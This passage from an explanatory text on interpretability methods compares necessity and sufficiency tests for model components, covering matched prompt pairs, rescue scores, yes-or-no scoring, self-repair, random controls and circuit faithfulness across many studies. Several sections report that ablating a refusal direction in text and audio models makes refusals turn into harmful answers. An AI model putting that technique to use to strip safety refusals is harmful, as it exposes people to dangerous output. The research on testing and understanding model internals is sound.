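rescue = (S − U) / (Y₁ − U)

This is the fraction of the lost behavior that returns. A high score means the earlier edit affected the behavior mainly through the component.

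Che and Li's results for Llama 3.1 8B show how the scores are calculated. They computed a known–unknown direction by difference of means, using entities that appeared in none of the tests. On 400 matched pairs, the unedited model abstained on 120 known-entity questions and 299 unknown-entity questions, a natural contrast of 179. Installing the direction raised known-entity abstentions from 120 to 280, so the installation score is 160/179, or 0.89. Removing it lowered unknown-entity abstentions only from 299 to 287, so the removal score is 12/179, or 0.07. An edit at layer 12 lowered unknown-entity abstentions from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction at layer 15 raised them to 262, so the rescue score is 13/50, or 0.26.

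The invented assistant's results were hard to interpret because the two tests differed, and this design removes most of those differences. Installation and removal use the same pairs, layer, token and scoring rule, and their scores have the same denominator. The component's "on" and "off" values both come from real prompts and mean the same thing in each test.

The entity pairs are still not minimal pairs. A question about a famous film and one about an obscure film share their wording except for the title, but the titles also differ in length and in whatever else the model associates with them. Some of the natural contrast may come from those differences rather than from familiarity. If so, a component that represented only familiarity could not score 1. The grammar pairs are much closer to minimal, since they differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural.

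### Scores for five components

| Component | Model | Pairs | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement features | Pythia-70M | 232 | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 148 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 148 | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
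| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 148 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

The agreement features are the clearest success. An earlier study had linked these 147 latents, at six places in the network, to choosing "is" after "the nurse" and "are" after "the nurses". Che and Li tested them on nouns the earlier study hadn't used. Swapping the features' values moved the model about 95 percent of the way from one verb to the other, in both directions. "Necessary and sufficient" is a fair summary of what these features do on sentences of this kind.

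The two published entity latents scored low. Installing the unknown-entity latent scored 0.12, a net gain of five abstentions out of a natural contrast of 41. The confidence interval for that score runs from −0.10 to 0.34, and none of the four scores for these latents is clearly different from zero. With only 148 pairs, the experiment can't tell a small contribution from none, but it makes it unlikely that either latent, swapped at this one token, accounts for most of the difference.

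The size of the edits helps explain why steering had looked so much stronger. On average, the unknown-entity latent differed by 4.6 units between the two prompts in a pair, but the published steering raised it by about 113 units, roughly 25 times as much. An edit that large could trigger abstention through later computations that ordinary changes in the latent never activate.

These findings don't directly contradict the results of Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit, which removed the direction throughout the network, because a direction can matter a great deal across all layers and very little at one token. But Che and Li do undermine the inference that, because steering works, the model normally uses the latent to decide whether to answer.

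The known–unknown directions were more effective than the latents, but their installation score was much higher than their removal score in Llama and lower in Gemma. In Llama, the confidence intervals are 0.84 to 0.95 for installation and 0.02 to 0.12 for removal. In Gemma, they are 0.12 to 0.42 for installation and 0.46 to 0.77 for removal. A researcher who ran only the installation test would have concluded that the direction carries nearly everything in Llama and rather little in Gemma, and would have concluded nearly the opposite from the removal test alone.

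A result from one test therefore can't replace a result from the other, even when a researcher has good reason to expect them to agree. Both tests used the same prompts, so mismatched prompts can't have caused this disagreement. When a study that uses different prompts for each test finds that a component is sufficient but not necessary, or the reverse, the difference in prompts is only one possible explanation.

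### One site or the whole network

Che and Li also ran a control with a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, computed with the method of Arditi and colleagues. Their prompts came in pairs that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. Setting the direction to its average value on refused prompts, at one layer and only at the last token, raised refusals by 29 points on 100 prompts. This was a useful check on the entity results because it showed that an edit within the natural range can change behavior when the component accounts for enough of that behavior.

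Removing the same direction gave very different results depending on where they did it. On the same 100 prompts:

| Edit | Where | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Set to its average value on answered prompts | One layer and token | −6 points |
| Set to zero | One layer and token | −5 points |
| Ablated | Every layer and token | −45 points |

A researcher who compared the 29-point rise with the 6-point fall would probably call the direction sufficient but hardly necessary. Comparing the same rise with the 45-point fall would suggest the reverse. Both comparisons use the same direction and model, so the conclusion depends on which removal the researcher ran.

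The right removal depends on what is being tested. Removing the direction at a single site is the proper counterpart to installing it at a single site, because both change the same number in the same place. Ablating the direction everywhere is a better test of whether the behavior can survive without it. Arditi and colleagues paired ablation everywhere with an edit to one layer.

The 45-point fall may also help explain the earlier finding that ablation couldn't stop Llama from refusing when it was told to refuse everything. Che and Li took their direction from the end of the prompt rather than from a finished reply. Their success in Gemma is some evidence that the source of the direction contributed to the earlier failure, although the models and instructions also differed.

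### When yes-or-no scoring hides an effect

Che and Li measured behavior differently for the agreement features, whose two scores matched, and the entity components. For verbs, they used the gap between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms, which can take any value. For entities, they recorded whether the model abstained in each reply. A yes-or-no measure can make a component look sufficient but not necessary even if it contributes the same amount in both tests.

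Suppose that a model abstains whenever some internal score is above zero, and that a component adds 3 to this score when it is on:

| | Comparison prompt | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −1: answers | 6: abstains |
| After the swap | 2: abstains | 3: abstains |

Installation succeeds completely (a score of 1) and removal fails completely (a score of 0), even though the swap moved the internal score by 3 each time, out of a total difference of 7. If the comparison prompt had started at −6 and the target at 1, installation would have failed and removal would have succeeded. Llama's results resemble the case in the table, and Gemma's resemble the reverse. The published rates don't show how close each prompt was to the point where the model changes its answer, so it is unknown whether starting scores explain these results.

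A study of models that take spoken input shows that the effect is real. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, measured refusal by a margin: how strongly the model favored words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", over words that open a helpful reply, such as "Sure". They ablated a refusal direction at one layer of each model, then separately checked how many refusals turned into harmful answers:

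| Model | Margin before ablation | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ablation lowered the margin by a similar amount in all four models, but its effect on the replies ranged from large to none. In the two models whose replies changed most, the margin fell by more than its starting value. Foo and Lee caution that the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs, so the table can't show where each prompt's margin ended up. Still, a researcher who looked only at the replies would have called the direction important in Qwen2.5-Omni and irrelevant in DeSTA.

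When Foo and Lee used the margin, adding and removing the direction changed it by similar amounts. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni on 238 pairs of harmful and harmless requests from four categories of harm that they had left out when computing the direction. Ablating the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin on the harmful requests by 7.10, and adding it to their harmless partners raised the margin by 7.24. The added amount was the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so it was close to a natural value. Random directions had almost no effect on either set.

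They also recorded each harmful prompt's own value along the direction, ablated the direction, and then added the value back. This restored 95 percent of the lost margin on average, compared with none for a random direction. Che and Li's rescue tests whether one component can undo the damage from a change at an earlier layer, but Foo and Lee undo their own edit at the layer where they made it. Their recovery should be near 100 percent if the ablation had no important side effects, so the result is mainly a check on the ablation.

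Their pairs also show how hard it is to match prompts. The two prompts in each pair share a topic. For example, a request to write malware is paired with a prompt about how security teams contain it. But the harmless prompts come from templates, while the harmful ones are ordinary commands. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction using naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect of ablating it fell from −7.10 to −1.79. Much of the original effect may therefore depend on the form of the prompts. Both tests shared this flaw because they used the same pairs, so their results could agree closely (7.10 and 7.24) despite it.

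### Compensation by other components

Che and Li suggest self-repair as another possible reason why removal had so little effect in Llama. In self-repair, later layers make up for what an edit takes away, as backup heads do.

An extreme example involves induction heads, which copy repeated text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested how much models gain from seeing a random sequence of tokens a second time. Ablating a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of that gain, with the smallest losses in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a much larger group of connected heads, 443 of the model's 1,024, removed 97 percent of the gain, while ablating an equal number of other heads removed about 3 percent. The capability depended on the group, but a test of only the five strongest heads could have missed this.

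The audio study has a similar result that is harder to interpret. Ablating the refusal direction at layer 8 alone changed the margin by only −0.10, but ablating the directions at layers 8 to 15 together changed it by −6.01. Later layers may have compensated for the layer 8 ablation, but the joint result doesn't establish this because layer 15 has a large effect by itself.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that, in many cases, compensation does not involve backup components switching on in response to a missing component. They gave four models true and false statements that differed only in the fact asserted, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for slightly more than half of its preference for the right verdict. They then varied these core neurons' activity in steps between its value on the true statement and its value on the false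 one.

Let λ be the strength of the core signal, where 1 is its natural value for the statement, 0 is the midpoint of the pair, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution E of a later component was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = a + γλ

Here a is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is how strongly the component responds to them. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which pushes against the core signal even in the unedited model. Ablating the core neurons removes this opposition, which looks like repair. In Gemma 2 9B, one counterweight lowered the verdict margin by 2.1 in the unedited model and raised it by 3.9 when the core signal was strongly reversed.

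Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the core signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for other components. They fitted lines to the results at three strengths, and these lines predicted the results at two intermediate strengths fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variation depending on the model. Beyond λ = −1 the response leveled off, so the formula holds only within the natural range.

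The formula also implies that in matched tests, a counterweight that responds in proportion to the core signal should weaken installation as much as removal, because installing the signal also strengthens the counterweight. This would make both scores too low without creating a gap between them. Such a counterweight could explain Llama's scores of 0.89 and 0.07 only if something else, such as yes-or-no scoring, affected the two tests differently.

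A genuine backup could explain the gap without that help, because it makes the circuit behave like an OR. But then restoring the direction should be enough to bring the behavior back, so the rescue score should be high. In Llama, it was only 0.26. Che and Li point out that compensation might also have lowered this score, but a simple backup doesn't fit all three results.

### How the edit writes a value into the model

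There are several ways to install a value in a latent, and the agreement features show how much the choice can matter. Che and Li's standard method adds the required amount of each latent's direction to the activation. Because these directions overlap, the values the autoencoder computes from the edited activation may differ from the requested ones. Their second method searches for a change to the activation that makes the autoencoder compute almost exactly the requested values.

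| Method | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the latents' directions | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 |
| Match the autoencoder's reading | 0.799 | 0.981 | 0.560 |

The method that came closer to the requested values was worse at reproducing the behavior. Che and Li explain that later layers take the activation itself as input, not the autoencoder's description of it. Two edits can have nearly identical autoencoder descriptions and still change different parts of the activation.

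The choice of method hardly affected the results of removal, but it did affect those of installation and especially rescue. With the second method alone, the features would have seemed somewhat more necessary than sufficient, even though the pairs were the same. A yes-or-no score would not have shown this difference, because after installation the model preferred the intended verb in 229 of 232 pairs with the first method and 230 with the second.

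### Why both tests need random controls

Removal and addition tests can also differ in how easy they are to pass by accident. Birardi and Paulo (2026) measured this in Gemma 2 2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. An attribution graph shows which internal features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Birardi and Paulo grouped the features in these graphs by concept, such as "Texas" or "Austin", and tried to swap one answer for another. When the question asked for the capital of the state containing a city other than Dallas, they suppressed the features for that city, its state and the state's capital, amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checked whether the model wrote "Austin".

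Each run provides two results for the same prompt: whether the original answer disappeared and whether the intended one appeared. Birardi and Paulo compared their concept groups with random sets that had the same number of features in each layer:

| Question | Concept groups: original answer gone | Concept groups: new answer appears | Random features: original answer gone | Random features: new answer appears |
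|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

Random features eliminated the original answer in 74 to 88 percent of cases, and in three of the four domains they did so more often than the concept groups. Random features almost never produced the intended answer, however. Birardi and Paulo explain that an edit can eliminate an answer just by disrupting the computation, but producing a particular answer requires features that carry the right information.

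The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removal, because every run also amplified other features by a factor of 20. That amplification may have caused much of the disruption, and the best results came from much smaller factors, typically around 2.4 or 6.9. The success rate for addition depended heavily on the settings. When Birardi and Paulo searched for the best strength and combination of concepts for each pair, success on state capitals rose from 31.4 to 72.8 percent. Random features stayed below 8 percent in every domain even with a similar search over strengths, so the advantage over them didn't depend heavily on the settings.

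Random features could pass the sufficiency test but not the necessity test in a study by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They asked whether models use the same latents when they answer directly as when they first write out a chain of thought. They found the latents that were active in both cases and ran two tests on the direct answer. The necessity test removed the shared latents and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. The sufficiency test kept the shared latents and discarded everything else in the activation at that position.

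Both tests use questions that the model already answers, so the prompts match. Here "sufficient" has its other meaning, that a component maintains a behavior by itself. Across five models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, the shared latents restored on average 105 percent of the answer's original probability, measured from a zero-activation baseline. The figure can exceed 100 percent because discarding the other latents sometimes makes the model more confident.

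Random sets of the same size restored 45 percent on average, but the figure varied widely between models. On one set of science questions, random latents restored about 8 percent in Qwen3-8B and 92 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, almost any set of active latents of that size would have passed the test. This is partly because the random sets came from all the latents active during the direct answer, and in Llama about 70 percent of those were shared ones. A typical random set therefore contained most of the latents it was supposed to be a control for.

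The necessity test had better controls. Removing random latents that weren't shared usually had a much smaller effect than removing the shared ones. But removing the same number of the most active latents, whether shared or not, lowered the answer's probability about as much as removing the shared ones did. The shared latents may therefore matter because they are strongly active, rather than because the model also uses them in its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that the shared latents are necessary and sufficient, which the Qwen results support much better than the Llama results do.

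Whether an ablation test or a steering test is easier to pass by accident probably depends on the behavior. Disruption alone is unlikely to make a model write "Austin", but many different edits seem able to make it decline to answer, since that requires no particular fact. Two nearly perpendicular directions each made models refuse harmless requests, and an extreme value of the unknown-entity latent raised abstention, although a natural value barely did. A successful steering test may therefore be weaker evidence when the behavior is refusal or abstention than when it is a specific answer.

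## Results broken down by type of prompt

Matched pairs remove many of the differences between necessity and sufficiency tests, but Che and Li's scores are averages over many pairs. A component that accounts for all of a behavior on half the prompts and none of it on the rest could get the same score as one that accounts for half of it on every prompt. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal online note, warns that such an average can hide an edit that works on only some prompts. Results for individual prompts can distinguish these cases, and several groups have published them for swaps, steering and ablation.

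### Swapping values between every pair of inputs

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find such groups without deciding in advance how to divide the prompts. The method starts with a hypothesis about how the model solves a task, written as one or more variables, and a place in the model that might store each variable. To test a place, the researchers copy its value from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). The hypothesis predicts what the model should output after the swap. Researchers usually report only the share of swaps that give the predicted output, known as interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

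Li and colleagues use the individual results instead, in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that a failed swap counts against the hypothesis and not against the model's ability.
2. Find a candidate place for the variable, either by swapping the whole activation at one token or by training a search for the directions that make swaps work best.
3. Swap values between every pair of inputs, in both directions, and link two inputs only if both swaps give the predicted output. Then look for a group in which at least 98 percent of the possible links exist, set it aside, and repeat the search on the remaining inputs.
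4. Train a classifier to predict an input's group from its features, and test it on new inputs.

Finding the largest such group exactly would take far too long, so they approximate it. They start from each of the ten inputs with the most links, keep adding the input that leaves the group most densely linked, and use the largest group they get.

The method is relevant to necessity and sufficiency because it requires both directions. Suppose the variable is a yes-or-no answer, which is "yes" for the first input in a pair and "no" for the second. Copying the "yes" value into the second input installs the "yes", and copying the "no" value into the first removes it. A link means that the same pair passed both tests.

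### A logic task with a known rule

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a task whose rule they had chosen themselves. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, to read six tokens, t₀ to t₅, and answer true or false according to this rule:

((t₂ ≠ t₄) and (t₀ ≠ t₅)) or (t₁ = t₃)

The rule is (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where o₁, o₂ and o₃ stand for the three comparisons. It has the same form as the earlier example of a behavior with a second cause, (A and B) or C. The trained model answered 99.7 percent of test inputs correctly.

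The experiment deliberately began with an incomplete hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. At one token in layer 7, before the model had finished computing the answer, swap accuracy was about 0.78. The inputs were then grouped, and in the main group o₁ and o₂ were never both true. For these inputs, the rule reduces to o₃, so a place that stores only o₃ is indistinguishable from one that stores the answer. Within this group, the incomplete hypothesis was almost perfectly accurate.

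We can check that a place storing only o₃ would score about 0.78 overall. Suppose that the three comparisons are independent and that each is true half the time. After a swap, the model combines the source's o₃ with the base's o₁ and o₂, while the hypothesis predicts the source's answer. If the source's o₃ is true, the output and the prediction are both true. If it is false, they agree only when "o₁ and o₂" has the same value in both inputs, which has a probability of 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The expected accuracy is therefore

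0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81

This is close to the measured figure. But a place that stored an unreliable copy of the full answer could also score 0.78, and only the pattern of successes and failures distinguishes the two cases.

Swaps also succeeded in the other group, where o₁ and o₂ were both true, but this is much weaker evidence. In that group the answer is true whatever o₃ is, so the hypothesis predicts "true" after every swap within the group, and the model would give that answer even if the place stored nothing.

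Li and colleagues then added "o₁ and o₂" to the hypothesis as a second variable and repeated the procedure at an earlier layer. This time, o₁ was always false in the main group, so "o₁ and o₂" was also always false, and again no swap within the group should have changed it. Separate searches provide better evidence because they found o₃ and o₁ directly at the two places. Li and colleagues conclude that the model computes the rule in the form given above, and not in the equivalent form (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

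If they are right, the model runs the same computation on every input, and the slices differ only in which part of it decides the answer. Making o₃ false always makes the answer false when o₁ and o₂ are not both true, but never when they are. A necessity test on the same component would therefore give 100 percent on the first slice and zero on the second.

### Positions in a list and languages of cities

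The second task was entity binding, or keeping track of which things in a text belong together. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant sentence and then retrieves the name from it. Li and colleagues swapped the layer 15 activation at the question's last token between all pairs of 512 prompts that the model had answered correctly, making more than 260,000 swaps.

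Only 24 percent of the pairs were linked. The densely linked group consisted mostly of questions about the first three sentences or the last one, while the rest mostly asked about sentences in the middle. An earlier study had found the same pattern by measuring accuracy at each position. The new method found this boundary without instructions to compare positions, which is a good sign that it works. The success within the group is also informative, because most of the swaps were between different positions and should have changed the answer.

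Li and colleagues then used two classifiers to select prompts on which the hypothesis should hold:

| Information used by the classifier | Swap accuracy among selected prompts | Pairs with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the relevant sentence | 90% | 81% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 98% | 97% |

Position therefore explains most of the boundary but probably not all of it. Dividing the prompts only by position would include some on which the hypothesis fails.

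The third task was factual recall. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for directions that store the language spoken in a city separately from its country, continent, time zone and coordinates. Swap accuracy on held-out data was only 14.3 percent, and about 10 percent of pairs had a link. Yet the method found two groups with accuracy of about 98 percent, one mostly of English-speaking cities and the other mostly of Spanish-speaking ones. A classifier based on latents predicted group membership with 90 percent accuracy.

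Li and colleagues interpret this as a representation that separates a few major languages but doesn't capture language in general. But when a researcher swaps the language between two English-speaking cities, the answer should still be "English", so an edit that did nothing would pass every test of this kind. It would also produce groups that each share a language. The 98 percent may therefore show only that the edit didn't disrupt the model. Swaps between different languages could show that the directions carry the language, but those mostly failed.

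High accuracy on a group of prompts is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the group's swaps should have changed the output. A floor effect causes the same problem in an ablation test.

### Steering that moves some prompts backwards

Steering results take less work to break down by prompt, because a researcher needs only each prompt's score before and after the edit. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty, political views and attitudes to risk. They computed each steering vector as the difference in mean activations between answers that showed the trait and answers that didn't. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths, some negative, and measured how strongly each model preferred the answer that showed the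 trait.

The slope of that preference against steering strength measures how well steering works on a prompt, and a negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, almost half of the prompts had negative slopes. In a dataset about support for gun rights, described in the note on population averages, the average preference rose smoothly with steering strength even though it fell on many individual prompts.

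In some datasets, the slopes formed two clusters, as one would expect if a dataset mixed two behaviors. Tan and colleagues suggest that some traits that are hard to steer may be several separate behaviors inside the model. But they also found that steering was often easier when the trait's answer had a particular label, such as "A" or "Yes", even though they had balanced the labels in the training data. This explained much of the variation between prompts in some datasets, while in others most of it remained unexplained. Two clusters could therefore reflect the format of the answers rather than the trait.

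In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the training data, using 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and the same Llama model. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test prompts, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. Braun analyzes the same experiments more fully in a 2025 thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, posted online in 2026.

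Each pair of training answers gives one activation difference, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. In datasets where the differences pointed in similar directions to the average, steering had larger effects and fewer prompts moved opposite to the intended direction. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel. For example, the differences (1, 4) and (1, −4) are each about 4.1 units long, but their average, (1, 0), is only 1 unit long. Steering with this average moves every prompt slightly along the first coordinate but doesn't change the second, where most of each difference lies.

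Braun measured this cancellation by dividing the average length of the individual differences by the length of the steering vector. The ratio, which is 1 if all the differences point the same way, was around 2 in the most steerable datasets and above 4 in the least steerable ones. The lengths of the individual differences varied by about the same relative amount in every dataset, so disagreement in direction is the more likely explanation for unreliable steering.

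A high ratio is a useful warning sign because a researcher can compute it before steering anything, but it doesn't show that a dataset contains separate slices. The ratio would be high if the dataset had two opposed groups, but also if every difference contained a lot of unrelated variation. A researcher would have to check whether the differences form clusters to tell these cases apart.

Braun also computed steering vectors from seven types of training prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same trait ranged from 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, to 0.86. The vectors still had similar effects when averaged over all datasets, and datasets that were easy to steer with one vector were usually easy to steer with the others. The agreement was much weaker for individual prompts. Vectors computed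 from prompts with five worked examples tended to succeed where many of the others did poorly. Two vectors can therefore look equally sufficient on average but work on different prompts.

On some prompts, steering shifts the model's preference opposite to the intended direction, so researchers can't safely assume monotonicity when they use steering results to estimate the probability of necessity and sufficiency. The size of the problem is unclear because a shift in preference doesn't always change the model's answer. The steering evidence also comes only from multiple-choice questions and two fairly old models, so the share of prompts with opposite shifts could be quite different when current models write full replies.

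### How a circuit's score depends on the test

A circuit is a small set of components, and often the connections between them, that researchers believe performs a task. Its faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full model's behavior when researchers ablate everything else. Barez and colleagues' sufficiency score measures much the same thing.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested how much faithfulness scores depend on details of the experiment. Its main example was the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which identifies indirect objects. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". Researchers call this order of names ABBA, where A is the correct name. If the prompt starts with "When John and Mary" instead, the order is BABA. The original study found that the circuit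 preserved 87 percent of the model's preference for the correct name over the other one.

Miller and colleagues then varied the test:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit, not whole attention heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% at the circuit's own tokens |
| Copy in activations from another prompt, not an average over prompts | Lower |
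| Ignore which tokens each part of the circuit is supposed to act on | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the average | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, not the raw preferences | Much higher |
| Test BABA prompts, not ABBA prompts | Higher |

To illustrate the fifth change, suppose that the full model prefers the correct name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and that the circuit alone prefers it by 3 and 2. The original method divides the circuit's total by the model's total, 5 by 5, which gives 100 percent even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. The percentages for the individual prompts are 75 and 200, which average about 138.

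Scores for individual prompts also varied widely in the real data. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the calculation divides by the full model's preference, which was close to zero on those prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts.

One experiment used an existing tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its mechanism was not in doubt. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection look necessary. Copying its value from another prompt preserves the information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection looks unnecessary. Both results are correct, because zeroing tests whether the model needs the connection to produce the output at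 all, while copying tests whether the model needs it to tell one prompt from another.

If an ablation test replaces values with zeros and a sufficiency test copies values between prompts, the two tests can examine different tasks even when the prompts are identical.

### What later studies of circuits found

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) may explain the gap between ABBA and BABA prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed one ABBA group and one BABA group. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups that followed the wording of the sentence.

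GPT-2 used many of the same components on both groups of prompts, but those components received different information. On BABA prompts, one attention head that copies the correct name to the output used a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". That signal can't identify the correct name on ABBA prompts, because the correct name comes first, so the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these labels, so they are only suggestive. But they fit a case in the note on population averages, where a latent that seemed important for the whole task turned out to be active only on BABA prompts. Ablating the head could remove the behavior in both groups, while ablating one of its inputs might remove it in only one, so the size of the ablated component affects whether a researcher sees a difference between the groups.

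Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that a high score doesn't mean there is only one mechanism. They mixed addition problems with entity-binding questions and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
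| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixed dataset did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Nearly all of its connections also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits, so it was mostly a combination of the two. A researcher who thought the mixed dataset captured a single behavior could not have told from the score that it contained two tasks.

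Rai and colleagues then varied the prompts within a single task, for example by adding a third person or changing the sentence structure. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant of the same task. Across four tasks and three models, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs, only one transferred in 86, and neither transferred in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item and 0.27 on the eighth. The 7 pairs are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms, because when only one circuit transfers, it may contain all of the other one. In a task where the model continues a repeated sequence, every circuit transferred, so changing the prompts doesn't always reveal a new mechanism.

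Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much more consistency, at least on a coarse scale. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks, using five models. When the units were attention heads and whole multilayer perceptrons, those that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits typically made up 89 percent of an example's circuit. When the units were individual neurons, the figure was only 4 percent.

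The larger units seem to recur across prompts because the model uses them for nearly everything, which makes their consistency less reassuring. Under one of the two methods for finding circuits, ablating a different task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points. The two methods also produced quite different circuits for the same task, which adds to Miller and colleagues' concern about measurement. But Li and Subramani's main conclusions held whether they replaced activations with zeros or averages. The choice of ablation can change a circuit's score a lot without changing every comparison between circuits.

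### Can a researcher trust groups found after the fact?

A search for groups of inputs that fit a hypothesis will usually find some, so the groups' high accuracy is partly a result of the search. A group's size is a rough guide to whether it could have arisen by chance. If 24 percent of the links among 512 inputs were placed at random, the largest fully linked group would typically have about eight inputs. If Li and colleagues' entity-binding group contained most of the questions about its four positions, it would have around 200 inputs, far more than chance would produce. But their search also accepts groups of only two inputs, and a group that small would mean little without further evidence.

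Trying many ways to divide the data creates a similar risk. If none of 20 independent splits made any real difference, there would still be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed a 5 percent significance test. In a discussion below the note on population averages, its author warns against testing one explanation for the variation after another, or removing prompts until the variation disappears, because both resemble p-hacking. The author recommends reporting the variance alongside the average, which avoids the problem but doesn't show which groups of prompts differ.

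Held-out inputs are a better safeguard. Li and colleagues reserved a fifth of their inputs to test whether the classifiers could predict group membership, which is good evidence that the boundaries aren't accidents of the sample. But the held-out inputs used the same templates as the rest, so the test can't show whether a boundary would survive a change of wording, and the Pythia circuits suggest that wording can matter. Predicting membership also doesn't show that a group is meaningful. A classifier could easily learn to recognize English-speaking cities even if the edit between them did nothing.

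Rai and colleagues grouped examples by which connections mattered for each one, found a circuit for each group, and compared the results with those from random groups, a control that Li and colleagues' method lacks. They told the algorithm how many groups to form because the automatic method produced too many. In the 7 pairs where neither circuit had transferred, their grouping largely separated the two variants, and the circuits showed a clear division in 4 of the 7, compared with 2 for random groups. In the other 129 pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than chance. Clustering may therefore find large differences between prompts but miss subtle ones.

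The groups in Li and colleagues' method also depend on the hypothesis. If they had first proposed that the place in layer 7 stored o₃, swaps would probably have succeeded on nearly all inputs, and the split would not have appeared. The split shows which inputs don't fit the hypothesis that this place stores the answer. It is useful for correcting that hypothesis but isn't a permanent division of the task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested hypotheses with one variable, and that large groups may be hard to find when several variables interact.

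All three tasks have a single correct answer, so the result of each swap is easy to predict. Predicting the result would be harder for refusal, but a researcher could start with one yes-or-no variable for whether the model declines. If refusals of dangerous requests, vague requests and forbidden topics all depend on the same direction, swapping its value between any of these prompts and an ordinary request should change whether the model declines. If the swap has this effect only for dangerous requests, the direction is probably specific to them.

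## Building a dataset that keeps the behavior fixed across both tests

Swapping values between every pair of inputs worked well on tasks with one correct answer. Open-ended behaviors, such as refusing a request or recommending a doctor, need more preparation. The researcher has to decide what counts as the behavior and which prompts the claim will cover before running any edit, and then run every edit on every prompt. The invented study of professional advice skipped both steps, ablating v only on health questions and steering with v only on cooking questions.

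### Population, slices and score

The dataset should be sampled from the population the claim covers. A researcher who wants to write about "advice to consult a professional" should sample from everything users ask the assistant, then sort the cases where it gives this advice into slices by reason. The reasons might be a worrying symptom, legal trouble, and an instruction from the company to refer every customer to an expert. The researcher should also record the share of cases in each slice, because these shares are the weights for any overall figure.

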